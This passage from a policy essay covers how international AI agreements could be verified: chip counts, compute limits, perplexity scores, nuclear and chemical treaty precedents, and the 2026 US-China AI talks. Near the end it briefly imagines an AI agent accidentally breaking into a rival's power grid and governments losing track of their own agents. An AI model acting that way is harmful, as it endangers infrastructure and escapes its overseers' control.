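Chips are the most promising thing to count. The world has the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, and the largest data centers use more than a gigawatt of electricity, enough for satellites and power companies to detect. Existing records miss some smuggled chips, however, and a count would not show inspectors what the chips were doing. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips save occasional copies of the weights they are working on, so that a developer could later prove which training run produced them. An inspector could check this by rerunning small parts of the training. No government requires this yet, and chips built before such a rule would need software changes.

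A limit on computing power would cover the largest new models but miss models that only match older capabilities. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take a few thousand H100s, roughly one chip in 5,000 worldwide, about 100 days. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, whereas a plutonium bomb cannot be made with much less than a few kilograms of plutonium.

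Once training ends, verification becomes much harder. At one byte per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An agreement could plausibly limit who trains new models above a certain size, but not who keeps copies of existing ones.

OpenAI has proposed measuring the models directly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-four chance would score 4, and better models score lower. An employee of METR, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much recent progress seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *OpenAI Shares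 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

Perplexity also does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. Outsiders cannot yet reproduce the score because OpenAI computes it with its own software. A neutral body could solve part of that problem by testing every company's models on the same secret texts.

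### Why the 1946 plan rested on public ownership

The United States faced a similar verification problem in 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on international control of atomic energy, and Lilienthal headed its consultants, who included Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto and General Electric. Their report, later known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, began by rejecting the obvious approach, which was to let countries run their own plants if they agreed not to make bombs, and to have inspectors enforce the agreement.

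The consultants reasoned that most of the work for a power reactor and for a bomb is the same, so an inspector would have to judge a country's intentions from identical equipment. Inspectors would also need to be everywhere, and able scientists would not want a career policing other people's work. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as using small research reactors, under license.

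Ownership would make violations easy to recognize. If only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, any national enrichment plant would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that a country that seized those on its territory would gain no great advantage and the others would have perhaps a year's warning before it had bombs.

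Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. It added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet government wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. At the end of December, days after Kurchatov's first chain reaction, the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out.

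The US government could offer this plan in 1946 because it owned the plants. In an AI version, an international body would run all the largest training projects, and Washington would first have to buy or seize companies worth trillions of dollars. The reasoning about motives still applies. A training run for a medical assistant looks much like one for a cyber weapon, so a rule that only one institution may train models above a certain size would be easier to check than a rule about purposes. But it would also create the single powerful project that Hadshar and her colleagues worry about, though with several governments in charge instead of one.

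### How treaties reach private companies

Later treaties took the approach that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection of all peaceful nuclear material on their territory, whoever owns it. In Japan, for example, a private power company keeps records for the government, which reports to the IAEA, and IAEA inspectors then check the plant. The company is not a party to the treaty, but national law requires it to comply.

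Chemicals are a closer match for AI because many dangerous ones have ordinary uses and are made by private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each government to outlaw chemical weapons for people and companies under its jurisdiction. International inspectors visit commercial factories as well as military sites. American chemical companies supported the treaty, partly because it restricts trade with countries that stay out.

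The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have provided for visits, in part because they might expose companies' trade secrets. The same difficulty has already arisen in AI. Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories have withheld some of it to protect their intellectual property. American companies already limit what American evaluators can see, so they will show a Chinese inspector much less.

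Private ownership makes verification easier in some ways. A company files accounts, rents servers from other companies, loses staff to competitors and faces a regulator whose interests differ from its own, all of which leaves evidence. When the state is itself the developer, the government that should enforce a treaty might also break it, as the Soviet government did with Biopreparat. Beijing could impose a limit on its companies faster than Washington could, but other countries would have more trouble confirming that the limit also covered the army.

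### The US-China talks of late 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start regular talks on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither statement limits training or grants inspection rights.

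US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10, before Trump's next meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the talks should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

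An incident channel is useful even between rivals. If one country's AI agent accidentally broke into a rival's power grid, a quick message might prevent retaliation. But the receiving government would have to decide whether to believe the message, and a government that had lost track of its own agents might not know enough to send one.

In August 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because the two countries could not agree on how many inspections to allow. A first US-China limit on AI would probably follow the same pattern and cover what each side can observe for itself, such as the size and power use of new data centers.

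Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while tightening its chip controls. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he backs three bills to tighten them, including one for closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Tracking would help anyone who wanted to count China's chips. But tighter controls give Beijing another reason to finish its own chipmaking machines, and foreign suppliers would have no record of chips made in a secret plant.
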